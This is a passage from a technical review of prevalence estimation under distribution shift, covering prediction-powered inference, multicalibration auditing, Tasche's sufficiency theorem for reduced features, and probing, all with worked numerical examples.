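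Having only a few source labels for a type of case is hardly better than having none. If a type makes up 5% of the target but has only four source labels, the 95% margin for its rate can be about 49 percentage points either way. This contributes up to 2.5 points either way to the uncertainty in the prevalence, about the same as having no labels for that type.

With many features, exact overlap is too strict a test. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that in high-dimensional problems, the source typically fails to cover the target. If we require exact overlap, ε may be close to 1 and the interval useless. To narrow it, we have to treat similar cases as the same kind, which assumes that they have similar chances of being positive.

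*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which that assumption is false. The only feature is a number. Source cases lie at odd multiples of a small step and are all negative, while target cases lie at even multiples and are all positive. Covariate shift holds, since no value has different labels in the two populations. Counts of cases in each interval would be almost identical in the two populations, yet the prevalence is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. A smooth score and a smooth density ratio would both be wrong, and the doubly robust estimate would be close to 0.

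Formal overlap doesn't solve the problem because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, one can give the missing points a tiny probability without changing the outcome. The variance limit for the modified example is zero, since each feature determines its label, so a large-sample limit can be very far from what a real sample achieves. Ben-David and colleagues also construct pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the source data greatly improves the classifier in one and makes it much worse in the other.

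In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner prove that the total sample needed to learn a good classifier under covariate shift grows without bound with the number of possible cases, even under very strong assumptions about how the populations are related. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target cases. This is compatible with the finding that extra target cases hardly reduce the standard error, because the variance limit assumes enough data to learn η and w well, whereas the unlabelled data in the hardness results help the learner reach that point.

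### What a few target labels add

With labels for a small random sample of the target, prevalence can be estimated without assuming covariate shift or overlap with the source. The share of positives in that sample is already an unbiased estimate. Prediction-powered inference improves on it by averaging the classifier's scores s(X) over all the target cases, then adding the mean of Y − s(X) over the labelled ones. This is the doubly robust estimator with the labelled target sample in place of the source, so the density ratio is 1 and the bias is zero however bad the scores are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes when a language model supplies the predictions.

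Removing the assumption costs precision. The table compares the best achievable standard errors in the three-type example, with η as the score.

| Data | Relies on covariate shift? | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 target labels | No | 0.049 |
| 100 target labels, 10,000 unlabelled target cases | No | 0.045 |
| 100 target labels, 1,000 source labels | Yes | 0.025 |
| 1,000 source labels, 10,000 unlabelled target cases | Yes | 0.018 |
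| All three | Yes | 0.017 |

The variance of a target label is 0.2356. The features explain 0.0336 of this (Var_Q(η)), and the remaining 0.202 is chance variation among cases with the same features. Unlabelled target cases reduce only the error due to the explained part, so here they add little precision beyond what the 100 labels give. Source labels reduce the error due to the unexplained part, provided that covariate shift holds. Qiu and colleagues show that, in general, source labels help most when the features explain little of the variance, and unlabelled target cases help most when the features explain a lot.

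They also prove that the benefit of source labels always carries a risk. Under the usual models of the problem, an estimator that keeps its guarantees however badly we estimate η and w can be no more precise than one that uses only the target labels. Unlabelled target cases involve no such trade-off, because the labelled target sample is a random part of the same population.

In this example, 1,000 source labels give a standard error of 0.018 under covariate shift. Without that assumption, it would take about 640 random target labels, combined with the unlabelled cases, to match this precision. With only 100 target labels, using them instead of the source labels gives a smaller typical error if a failure of the assumption or the models would bias the source-based estimate by more than about 4 percentage points.

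The same 100 labels can also be used to check an estimate that relies on source labels. Qiu and colleagues test whether such an estimate differs from the share of positives among the target labels by more than chance allows. They stress that this tests the estimate, not the covariate shift assumption, which can fail without affecting the prevalence. A small sample is likely to detect only large errors. Checking the coarse score's average against the 100 labels would detect its 12-point bias about three times in four, but would detect a 4-point bias only about one time in seven.

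Researchers who classify text with language models increasingly use this kind of correction. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to 17.7 million tweets, with human labels for 1,000 drawn at random. Because the full set is so large, nearly all the sampling error comes from the 1,000 labelled tweets. If the classifier were wrong about a category in 15% of tweets, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points. The study also estimates each political camp separately, using only that camp's labelled tweets. This avoids assuming that the classifier makes the same errors in every camp, but it leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

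When predictions are poor, correcting with them can give a wider interval than using the labels alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates 500 items with a prevalence of 30%, 50 of them labelled. The intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, as they should. Their average width was 0.19 in the best setting but 0.34 and 0.43 in the other two, where the ratings separated the classes poorly. By the standard formula, the 50 labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. A simple remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor between 0 and 1 in both parts of the estimate, choosing the factor that minimises the variance. With a factor of 0, the estimate uses only the labelled sample.

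Labeling a random sample is also an inefficient way to find rare mistakes. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of the postings are positive, and a language model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings therefore contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction depends on them. That number would vary by about 4 in either direction by chance, which makes the estimated prevalence uncertain by 1.6 percentage points.

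*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, instead corrects for its automated judge's errors by adjusted count, using true and false positive rates estimated from annotated data. The annotated sample can have a different prevalence from the new cases, but the error rates must be the same in both. The benchmark's intervals are computed by resampling the annotations as well, so they include the uncertainty in those rates.

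Very rare classes require many target labels under any design. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where 0.1% of content violates policy. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about as many false positives as true positives. A sample of 10,000 labelled negatives would contain only about 10 false positives, so the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of about a third of its value. Without a classifier, it would take about 25,000 randomly sampled and labelled items to estimate the prevalence with a standard error of one fifth of its value.

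## Can one predictor give correct prevalences for many populations?

Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator both require estimating a new density ratio for every target population. That is impractical when a model's builder doesn't know where people will use it. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, give the example of clinical risk calculators, which many hospitals adopt without access to the patient records behind them. One of these, the Framingham score for heart disease, overestimates risk in Asian populations. A hospital can average the published scores over its own patients, but it can't correct the average with source labels it has never seen. The builder would have to prepare the score, using only source labels, so that its average is correct in populations nobody has specified yet.

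### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The error of an average score is the mean of the source residuals Y − s(X), weighted by the density ratio. The builder doesn't know the ratio but can try to make the weighted mean small for many possible weightings at once. Let F be a class of functions of the features, for example one function for each age group that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. A score is multiaccurate for F, with tolerance α, if

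|E_P[f(X)(Y − s(X))]| ≤ α for every f in F.

Multicalibration imposes the same condition at each score level. Write 1{s(X) = v} for a quantity that is 1 when the score equals v and 0 otherwise. The condition is then

Σ_v |E_P[f(X)(Y − v) 1{s(X) = v}]| ≤ α for every f in F.

If F contains only the constant function 1, multiaccuracy means that the average score is close to the source prevalence, and multicalibration means that the expected calibration error is at most α.

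Multicalibration and multiaccuracy both come from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) were concerned that lenders could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average score. Such scores are calibrated on the group but harm the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires calibration on many overlapping subgroups, which prevents this wherever a function in F picks out those members. Multiaccuracy is weaker because errors within a group can cancel. For example, if everyone in a group has a 1/2 chance of repaying, scoring half of them 0 and the other half 1 satisfies multiaccuracy for that group.

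### From small residuals to a correct prevalence

Take any function f in the class, and split the density ratio w into f and the remainder w − f. The error of the average score becomes

E_P[w(Y − s)] = E_P[f(Y − s)] + E_P[(w − f)(Y − s)].

A residual always lies between −1 and 1, so

|Q(Y = 1) − E_Q[s]| ≤ |E_P[f(Y − s)]| + E_P|w − f|.

Multiaccuracy keeps the first term below α. The second term measures how closely f approximates the density ratio. Building the score requires no information about the target, so the same score works for every target whose density ratio is close to some function in F. Repeating the argument at each score level shows that a multicalibrated score has an expected calibration error of at most α + E_P|w − f| on the target. In terms of the earlier covariance formula, multicalibration removes the covariance between η and every weighting in the class.

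The approximation can also be a weighted sum of functions in F, and α is then multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If F contains one indicator for each type in the three-type example, the density ratio is 0.25 times the indicator of A, plus 1.75 times the indicator of B, plus the indicator of C. These coefficients sum to 3, so the prevalence error is at most 3α. Every other target made up of these three types has a similar bound, with its own coefficients.

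The bound is weak when the class F is too small. The coarse score, which is 0.4 for types A and B and 0.9 for type C, passes the test with α = 0 if F contains only the constant 1. But E_P|w − 1| is 0.6, so the bound allows an error of 60 percentage points. Adding an indicator for "A or B" doesn't help, because no combination of these functions gives A and B different weights. The actual error is 12 points, and the bound is much larger because it allows every residual to be as large as 1. Replacing Y with η in the second term gives a bound of E_P[|w − f| × |η − s|], which equals 0.12 here, but calculating it requires knowing η.

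### The auditing algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a procedure for groups. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned its search for badly scored groups into a regression, which they call auditing. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take labelled source cases that played no part in training, and compute the residuals Y − s(X).
2. Fit a simple model that predicts the residuals from the features, such as a small decision tree or ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). Call the fitted function f.
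3. On other labelled cases, compute the mean of f(X)(Y − s(X)). If it is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, add a multiple of f(X) to the score, cut off any values below 0 or above 1, and return to step 1.

For multicalibration, the search also runs separately within each band of scores.

With only three types, the auditor can check each type in turn and add that type's mean residual to its score. Suppose α = 0.01. The table shows each residual weighted by its type's share of the source.

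| Stage | Scores of A, B, C | Weighted residuals of A, B, C | Average score in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | −0.08, 0.08, 0 | 0.50 |
| After correcting A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.08, 0 | 0.48 |
| After correcting B | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.62 |

The overall residual is zero at the start, so the auditor can see the fault only by looking at A and B separately. Stopping after one update would have made the estimate slightly worse. After two updates, the average equals the true prevalence for this target and for any other mixture of the three types. If A and B swapped their target shares, for example, the average and the true prevalence would both be 0.38.

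The procedure must stop because every update brings the score closer to η. Adding a group's mean residual r to its scores lowers the mean squared gap between s and η by the group's share times r². An update happens only when the share times |r| exceeds α, so each one lowers the gap by more than α². The gap starts at no more than 1, so the procedure makes at most 1/α² updates. In the example, the gap falls from 0.032 to 0.016 and then to 0.

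This argument assumes that the auditor knows the group means exactly. With limited data, repeated audits eventually fit noise. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the updates shrink at a rate of at least 1/√T over T rounds, but finds in experiments that early stopping based on held-out data is still necessary. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a trade-off between calibration and predictive accuracy that depends on when the procedure stops.

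If F contained every possible function, it would include the function that is 1 where η exceeds s and −1 elsewhere. That function's weighted residual is the mean of |η − s|, so passing the audit would require knowing η almost exactly, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou point out is impossible from a small sample. Even for a restricted class, passing the audit shows only that this auditor found no violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding violations in an arbitrary class is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which has no known efficient general method.

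### Universal adaptability

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to estimating averages in unknown populations. It compares the average score with importance weighting, which survey researchers call propensity weighting. The propensity model is the discriminator.

Suppose an analyst chooses a family of propensity models, such as logistic regressions, and F contains all the weights these models produce. The theorem states that, for any target, the error of a multiaccurate score's average is at most the error of propensity weighting plus α plus the mean gap between the true density ratio and any one of these weights. They call such a score universally adaptable. Their paper uses the word "multicalibration" throughout, but they explain in a footnote that the condition is multiaccuracy, which is weaker but enough for the result. The bound derived above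 is slightly stronger because it omits the error of propensity weighting.

The method was tested on two American health surveys linked to death records. The source, NHANES III, had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years. The target, NHIS, had 19,738 people and a weighted death rate of 17.6%. The surveys had very different compositions. White people made up 43% of the source and 76% of the target, while people aged 75 or over made up 14% of the source and 7% of the target. The features included age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and health.

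The table gives absolute errors in percentage points for the whole target population and for 12 overlapping groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The group averages are calculated from the errors that Kim, Kern and colleagues list. A random forest produced the scores, and ridge regression was the auditor. The weighted forest was trained on source data reweighted to resemble the target.

| Method | Fitted to this target? | Whole target | Average over groups | Worst group |
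|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source death rate | No | 10.10 | 6.50 | 18.55 |
| Propensity weighting | Yes | 2.37 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| Propensity weighting, separate model per group | Yes | – | 1.66 | 5.23 |
| Weighted forest | Yes | 0.35 | 2.10 | 5.40 |
| Forest, no audit | No | 1.11 | 2.14 | 6.03 |
| Forest after audit | No | 0.52 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

The audited forest did best on the groups, although its builder used no target data. Most of the improvement in the overall estimate came from the forest, which reduced the error from 10.10 to 1.11 before any audit. The audit reduced it further to 0.52, but this improvement is less certain because each survey had about 20,000 people, and chance can move an estimate from a sample that size by a few tenths of a point.

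The benefit of auditing is clearer across the groups, where it reduced the error in 11 of the 12. The exception was people aged 75 or over, for whom the error rose from 0.51 to 2.19 percentage points. Among people aged 18 to 24, the audited forest overestimated the death rate by only 1.76 points, but the true rate was 2.2%, so the estimate was 79% too high. Propensity weighting was almost exactly right for that group.

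A second test shows how much the results depend on the class. The source was 31,319 online interviews by the Pew Research Center, and the outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election. Kim, Kern and colleagues estimated how the online sample differed from a higher-quality reference sample, then exaggerated that difference to create targets with increasingly extreme shifts. They modelled the difference separately with a plain logistic regression, a logistic regression with interactions between features, and a decision tree.

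Propensity weighting was nearly unbiased but very noisy under the logistic shifts. A forest audited with ridge regression had low error and was less noisy. A forest audited with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift but had considerable error under the logistic shifts, because trees approximated those particular density ratios badly. A builder who doesn't know the target population can't tell in advance which auditor will suit it.

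### Later work on covariate shift

Kern, Kim and Zhou extended the method to predicting how much a treatment will help each patient. They also proved that if the doubly robust estimator's weights belong to F, the plain average is nearly the same as the doubly robust estimate, because multiaccuracy has already made the estimator's correction term small. The plain average is therefore accurate if either the original model is right or F contains the weights. In their simulations, auditing reduced bias and squared error as the covariate shift grew. When there was no shift, methods designed for treatment effects could be more precise.

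*Multicalibration Boosting* describes more precisely which functions the final score is multicalibrated for. Each update changes the score, so the next audit can search for functions of both the new score and the features. Ye and Li prove that, with unlimited data and rounds, the score becomes multicalibrated for everything that sums of these functions can approximate, which may be a much richer class than the original. How well the score transfers then depends on how closely this larger class approximates the density ratio. In practice, boosting has to stop early, so the score may fall well short of this limit.

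They also warn against treating accuracy as a substitute for auditing. In their simulation, a random forest often had a smaller overall error than a linear model but a larger bias within subgroups. Unlike the forest, a linear regression without a penalty is automatically multiaccurate for linear functions on its training data, because its residuals there average zero when weighted by any of its features.

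Auditing also works for outcomes that researchers only partly observe, such as survival times in a study that ends before every patient has died. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) adapts auditing to such outcomes and reports results competitive with propensity weighting, both overall and within subgroups.

Multicalibration is computationally manageable even at a very large scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, with over a million predictions per second. In live comparisons, the method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. These comparisons are good evidence that the method is practical, but they did not test whether a score remains accurate in a new population.

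### How many labels are needed?

Rare groups add the most to the number of labels needed. For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that about log|F| / (δ²γ) labels are enough, ignoring smaller factors, where |F| is the number of groups, γ is the smallest group's share of the source and δ is the largest acceptable mean residual within any group. The number of groups has little effect because the bound grows only with its logarithm, but the bound is ten times as large when the smallest group makes up 1% of the source as when it makes up 10%.

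In the health surveys, the ethnic category "other" made up 1.55% of the source, or about 310 people. The audited forest's error for this group was 2.06 percentage points. A death rate estimated from a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2 points, so no choice of auditor can reduce the error much.

The prevalence bound leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, where a group makes up 1% of the source but half of the target, the group's density ratio is 50. If F contains the group's indicator, its coefficient is 50, and the group can contribute up to 50α to the error. Keeping this contribution within 2 percentage points requires α ≤ 0.0004. The variance limit for estimating prevalence under covariate shift still applies, since it holds even when the target is known.

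Multicalibration needs more labels than multiaccuracy because it also has to be right at each score level. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many it needs, up to logarithmic factors. For a tolerance of α, plain calibration takes about 1/α² labels and multicalibration about 1/α³, if the number of groups may grow slowly as α shrinks. Halving the tolerance therefore takes eight times as many labels for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for plain calibration. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues was guaranteed to work only with about 1/α⁷ labels on the same measure of error.

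The proof uses an example in which the chance of a positive rises in steps across roughly 1/α kinds of case. Although there are few groups, anyone building a multicalibrated score would have to work out the chance at nearly every step. If the number of groups is fixed, 1/α² samples are enough, because one can divide the population into cells by group membership and use the share of positives in each cell as its score. The number of cells can double with each added group, so this is practical only for a few groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a sample size of 1/α^(d+2) for predicting d averages at once, such as the probabilities of several classes.

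Estimating prevalence alone doesn't require the additional labels, because multiaccuracy is sufficient. The labels make the scores reliable for individual users in the new population.

### When P(Y | X) changes

Auditing a score on source data cannot detect errors that arise because the chance of a positive given the features is different in the target. Suppose two targets have the same shares of A, B and C as before, but the chance for type B is 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. Their prevalences are 0.62 and 0.41. Any score that depends only on the features has the same average in both, so its prevalence estimate must be wrong by at least 10.5 percentage points in one of them. The corrected score from the table passes every possible audit on the source, but its estimate is 21 percentage points too high in the second target.

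Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, study both situations. Under covariate shift, they prove that a multicalibrated score can have nearly the smallest possible squared error in every target, if the class is rich enough and contains the product of each of its functions and any of the density ratios. This guarantee has little practical use, because ensuring that a score with ten levels has a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible would require a squared multicalibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

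To go beyond covariate shift, they let the functions in F depend on the label as well as the features. The ratio becomes Q(x, y)/P(x, y), which can describe a change in P(Y | X). If F contains this ratio for every target of interest, a score that is exactly multicalibrated is calibrated on all of them. But such a score may not exist. None exists for the two targets above, because a score calibrated on both would have to average 0.62 on one and 0.41 on the other. When the functions depend only on the features, η always satisfies the multicalibration condition.

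Wu and colleagues therefore use labelled data from several environments, such as different regions, to look for a score that has the same relation to the label in all of them. This can mean dropping features that predict well in only some environments. The score is protected against shifts that combine the differences among those environments, but the method requires labels from each one, and a new hospital may differ in ways not seen among them.

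## Can the features be replaced by the classifier's yes-or-no verdict?

The methods described so far need an estimate of η, of the density ratio w, or of both, and rich features make these hard to get. A classifier's yes-or-no verdict is much easier to handle. It has only two values, so anyone can count how often each occurs in the target, and a modest labelled sample from the source is enough to estimate the share of positives behind each one. If those two shares also held in the target, the prevalence would follow at once:

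Q(Y = 1) = Q(yes) P(Y = 1 | yes) + Q(no) P(Y = 1 | no).

Nobody would have to model the features at all. Tasche examines this shortcut because a similar one works under label shift.

### Why a verdict is enough under label shift

Let Z = φ(X) be anything computed from the features, such as a verdict, a score or a few selected features. Under label shift, for either class y and any value z,

Q(Z = z | Y = y) = Q(φ(X) = z | Y = y) = P(φ(X) = z | Y = y) = P(Z = z | Y = y).

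The middle step holds because "φ(X) = z" is a statement about the features alone, and label shift preserves the distribution of the features within each class. Z therefore inherits the assumption, whatever φ is. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, point out that many prevalence estimators rest on this fact. For a verdict, it gives one equation with one unknown:

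Q(yes) = Q(Y = 1) P(yes | Y = 1) + Q(Y = 0) P(yes | Y = 0).

The earlier symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If 31% of the target patients have it, then 0.31 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), so the prevalence q is 30%. The adjusted count method solves this equation. Tasche notes that discarding the other features may increase the variance of the estimate, but the equation still holds.

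### Two normal classes

Covariate shift preserves the chance of a positive at each value of the features. A verdict groups many of these values together, and a shift can change their proportions within the group, so the chance of a positive given the verdict can change.

Tasche's example has a single feature. In the source, 30% of cases are positive. The feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. Bayes' theorem gives

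η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.97 − 1.5x)),

which reaches 0.5 at x = 1.31. In the target, the feature follows a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 1.47, which is also its overall variance in the source. η stays the same, and its average over the target is the true prevalence, 0.76.

Suppose we know only whether x is above 1.31, which is the verdict of the best possible classifier when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

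| Verdict | Share of source | Share of target | Rate of positives in source | Rate of positives in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| No | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The shortcut weights the source's rates by the target's shares of "yes" and "no" verdicts, which gives 0.84 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.17 = 0.63. This is 13 percentage points too low because many of the source's "yes" cases lie just above the cut-off, while the target's tend to lie well above it. The target's "no" cases also sit higher than the source's. Counting the "yes" verdicts would give 0.84, which is too high.

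Tasche plots the estimate against the classifier's threshold, and no threshold gives the true value. By the same calculation as above, the highest estimate is about 0.65, at a threshold near 1.7. At very low or very high thresholds, almost everyone gets the same verdict, so the estimate falls back towards the source prevalence of 0.30.

The error can also go the other way. In the three-type example, a classifier that thresholds η at 0.5 outputs "yes" for types B and C. Their combined rate of positives is 0.70 in the source but 0.67 in the target, where B is more common relative to C, so the shortcut gives 0.65 instead of 0.62.

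### Which simplifications keep covariate shift?

Let T(X) be a reduced version of the features. It is sufficient if it preserves the posterior probability:

P(Y = 1 | T(X) = T(x)) = η(x)

for every x, apart from a set of values with probability zero in the source. In other words, someone who knows T(x) can predict the label as well as someone who knows x. Tasche's Theorem 1 states that T is sufficient if and only if

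Q(Y = 1 | T(X)) = P(Y = 1 | T(X))

for every target Q that overlaps with the source and differs from it by covariate shift. A reduction that keeps covariate shift for all such targets must therefore keep everything the features reveal about the label.

One direction of the proof starts with a sufficient T, which means that all cases with T(X) = t have the same chance g(t) of being positive. Covariate shift doesn't change these chances. It may change the mix of cases with T(X) = t, but an average of equal numbers doesn't depend on the mix, so the target's positive rate among them is also g(t). Overlap is necessary here because sufficiency in the source implies nothing about cases that the source lacks.

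For the converse, suppose that T keeps covariate shift for every overlapping target, and again write g(t) for the source's rate of positives at t. Choose any group H of source cases by their features, for example all patients over 60, and let the target consist of that group alone. Selecting cases by their features doesn't change η, so this is covariate shift, and overlap holds because every target case comes from the source. By assumption, the rate of positives at each t is still g(t) inside the group. Averaging over the group gives

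mean of g(T(X)) over H = share of positives in H = mean of η(X) over H.

The equation must hold for every group with positive probability. If the group where η(x) > g(T(x)) had positive probability, the mean of η over it would be greater than the mean of g, which contradicts the equation. The same argument applies to the group where η(x) < g(T(x)). So η(x) = g(T(x)) with probability one, and T is sufficient.

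The targets in this second half are all subgroups of the source population, so a reduction that loses information already fails on some subgroup of the source. For example, the coarse score fails on type A, where it is 0.4 but the true rate is 0.2.

### What counts as sufficient

A verdict has two values, so it can be sufficient only if η has at most two values. This is possible even when the features include a continuous measurement that is informative about the label. If a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of a positive is 0.2 below one half and 0.8 above it, the verdict "above one half" is sufficient. Tasche's conclusion that no verdict can be sufficient with such a measurement is therefore slightly too strong. A sudden step in η is unusual, though. In the example of the normal classes, η rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so no yes-or-no verdict is sufficient.

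A score can do better than a yes-or-no verdict because it can have as many values as η. Tasche (2021) shows in *Calibrating sufficiently* that η is sufficient and that a score is sufficient exactly when it has no grouping error. Any score that ranks cases exactly as η does is also sufficient, even if it is badly calibrated. We can recover η by calibrating such a score on the source, and the result stays calibrated on every overlapping target under covariate shift.

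Tasche finds it plausible that higher classifier scores usually go with higher rates of positives, but much less plausible that the scores rank cases in the order that all the information in the features would give. One example in the 2021 paper uses two correlated measurements and a classifier that treats them as independent within each class. Even perfect calibration of its score leaves a grouping error, because the classifier has already given the same score to cases with different chances of being positive.

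Dropping features can also cause a loss of sufficiency. In the earlier example of an ageing population, the risk of disease depends only on age. Suppose the records also contain an irrelevant feature, such as whether the patient's file number is odd. Given both features, the risk is the same in both populations. If we drop age, the risk given the remaining feature equals the prevalence, which is 8% in the source and 14% in the target, so covariate shift no longer holds. Tasche gives a general version of this example.

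Domain-invariant representations, which are learned features that make source and target hard to tell apart, can destroy covariate shift too. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives an example in which each case has two numbers between −1 and 1 and is positive if the second is above zero. The two numbers have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either number alone has the same distribution in both populations and predicts the source labels perfectly, but the rule learned from the first number in the source is always wrong on the target.

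Theorem 1 doesn't directly cover that example, because the two populations don't overlap. The problem remains if we make them overlap by having the signs differ in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases. The first number still has the same distribution in both populations, but when it is negative, the rate of positives is 90% in the source and 10% in the target.

Exact invariance has a further drawback for estimating prevalence. If T(X) has the same distribution in both populations, then

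E_Q[g(T(X))] = E_P[g(T(X))] = P(Y = 1).

The average of any source-calibrated score built on T over the target is therefore the source prevalence, even if the target prevalence is different. If the prevalence has changed under covariate shift with overlap, an exactly invariant representation must have lost some of the information that explains the change.

The 2019 paper also states that, for general pairs of populations, covariate shift carries over to a representation only if the representation is invertible, meaning that the original features can be recovered from it. Theorem 1 shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. For example, a representation that merges two types of patient with the same risk is not invertible, but covariate shift still carries over because the merging doesn't affect η.

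### Targets for which a poor reduction still works

Theorem 1 covers all overlapping targets at once, so a reduction that is not sufficient can still keep covariate shift for some of them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) shows that the earlier formula for the true rate at a given score holds for any reduction T. A target's rate of positives at t therefore equals the source rate exactly when w and Y are uncorrelated among the source cases with T(X) = t. Tasche states the condition as independence, which is stronger than the formula requires. Suppose T merges three types that are equally common in the source, with chances of being positive of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 and density ratios of 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2. The density ratio and the label are then dependent, but the merged rate is 0.4 in both populations.

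Such a balance would usually arise by chance, but researchers can also create the condition by design. If they choose cases only by age group, w is constant within each age group, and covariate shift still holds when age group is the only feature kept, even if many other features affect the risk. Without a known design, checking the condition requires estimating w from the full features. Tasche warns that this may be no easier than estimating η.

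Damke and Hüllermeier face this problem in networks, for instance when they know the political opinions of people in one part of a social network and want the share holding each opinion in another part. Their solution keeps the label-shift equation but replaces the verdict's error rates with estimates for the target. For the positives,

Q(yes | Y = 1) = E_P[w(X) 1{yes} | Y = 1] / E_P[w(X) | Y = 1],

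where 1{yes} is 1 for a "yes" verdict and 0 otherwise. The formula is correct under covariate shift with overlap, but w depends on all the features again. With exact weights, the verdict is even redundant, because the denominator equals Q(Y = 1)/P(Y = 1). In the three-type example it is 1.24, and multiplying by the source prevalence of 0.50 gives 0.62 directly. With estimated weights, the ratio has the advantage that an error multiplying every weight by the same factor cancels.

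Theorem 1 also does not directly apply to targets that lie partly outside the source. Tasche suggests still using it in that case to check a representation for fatal flaws, since one that fails even when the source covers the target is hard to trust when coverage is only partial.

### Probing: many verdicts instead of one

A single yes-or-no verdict loses most of the information in η, but verdicts at many different cut-offs can determine η. Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, introduced probing, which estimates probabilities from such verdicts, and Tasche proposes using it to estimate prevalence.

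Classifiers differ in how they balance missed positives against false alarms. Suppose a missed positive has a loss of 1 − t and a false alarm has a loss of t, where t is between 0 and 1. At t = 0.1, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For a case with features x, the expected loss is t(1 − η(x)) for "yes" and (1 − t)η(x) for "no", so "yes" has the lower expected loss exactly when η(x) > t. The best classifier for these losses is therefore the verdict with cut-off t, and one can train it on source labels by weighting the positives by 1 − t and the negatives by t.

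The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose closely spaced values 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ < 1.
2. For each tᵢ from t₁ to tₙ, train a classifier on the source with the corresponding costs.
3. Give each case the score Z, the sum of the steps tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ over all classifiers that say "yes" to it.
4. Wherever the rule "Z > tᵢ" has a lower cost on the source than the i-th classifier, replace that classifier with the rule. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no replacement helps.
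5. Count the "yes" verdicts of each classifier in the target, and add up (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Q(classifier i says "yes").

To see why the sum approximates the prevalence, take a case with η(x) = 0.6. The ideal classifiers say "yes" to it at every cut-off below 0.6 and "no" at every higher one. They therefore say "yes" over 0.6 of the range from 0 to 1, and Z is close to 0.6. Averaging over the target gives

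Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Q(η(X) > tᵢ) ≈ ∫₀¹ Q(η(X) > t) dt = E_Q[η(X)] = Q(Y = 1).

In the example of the normal classes, where the true value is 0.761, ideal classifiers give 0.71 with nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.756 with 99 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. Both sums are too low because Z rounds η down to the nearest cut-off. Ten cut-offs at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each weighted by 0.1, give 0.764.

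Real classifiers can contradict one another, for example by saying "no" to a case at cut-off 0.4 and "yes" at 0.6. Step 4 deals with such conflicts. Tasche's 2021 paper, building on Langford and Zadrozny, also bounds the damage that imperfect classifiers can do:

E_P[(Z − η)²] ≤ 2 × (average excess cost over all t),

where the excess cost is how much more a classifier costs on the source than the best possible one for the same t. Noisy labels do not make this bound worse in themselves, because they raise the cost of the best classifier too.

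The bound applies to the source distribution, and the shift can magnify the errors. The error of the estimated prevalence is at most √(E_P[w²] × E_P[(Z − η)²]). In the three-type example, where E_P[w²] is 1.45, even an average excess cost of 0.001 allows an error of up to about 5 percentage points.

Probing also averages scores, because the sum in step 5 is the average of Z over the target. Everything said earlier about averaging scores therefore applies to it, including the danger from cases that are rare in the source. Probing also still involves estimating η. *Machine Learning Reductions*, a project page that lists Langford and Zadrozny's paper, describes probing as a way to do squared-loss regression with a classifier. Tasche's 2021 paper shows that the mean squared error of any score equals exactly twice its average cost over all cut-offs, so a model trained to minimize squared error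 is already trained to minimize that average cost.

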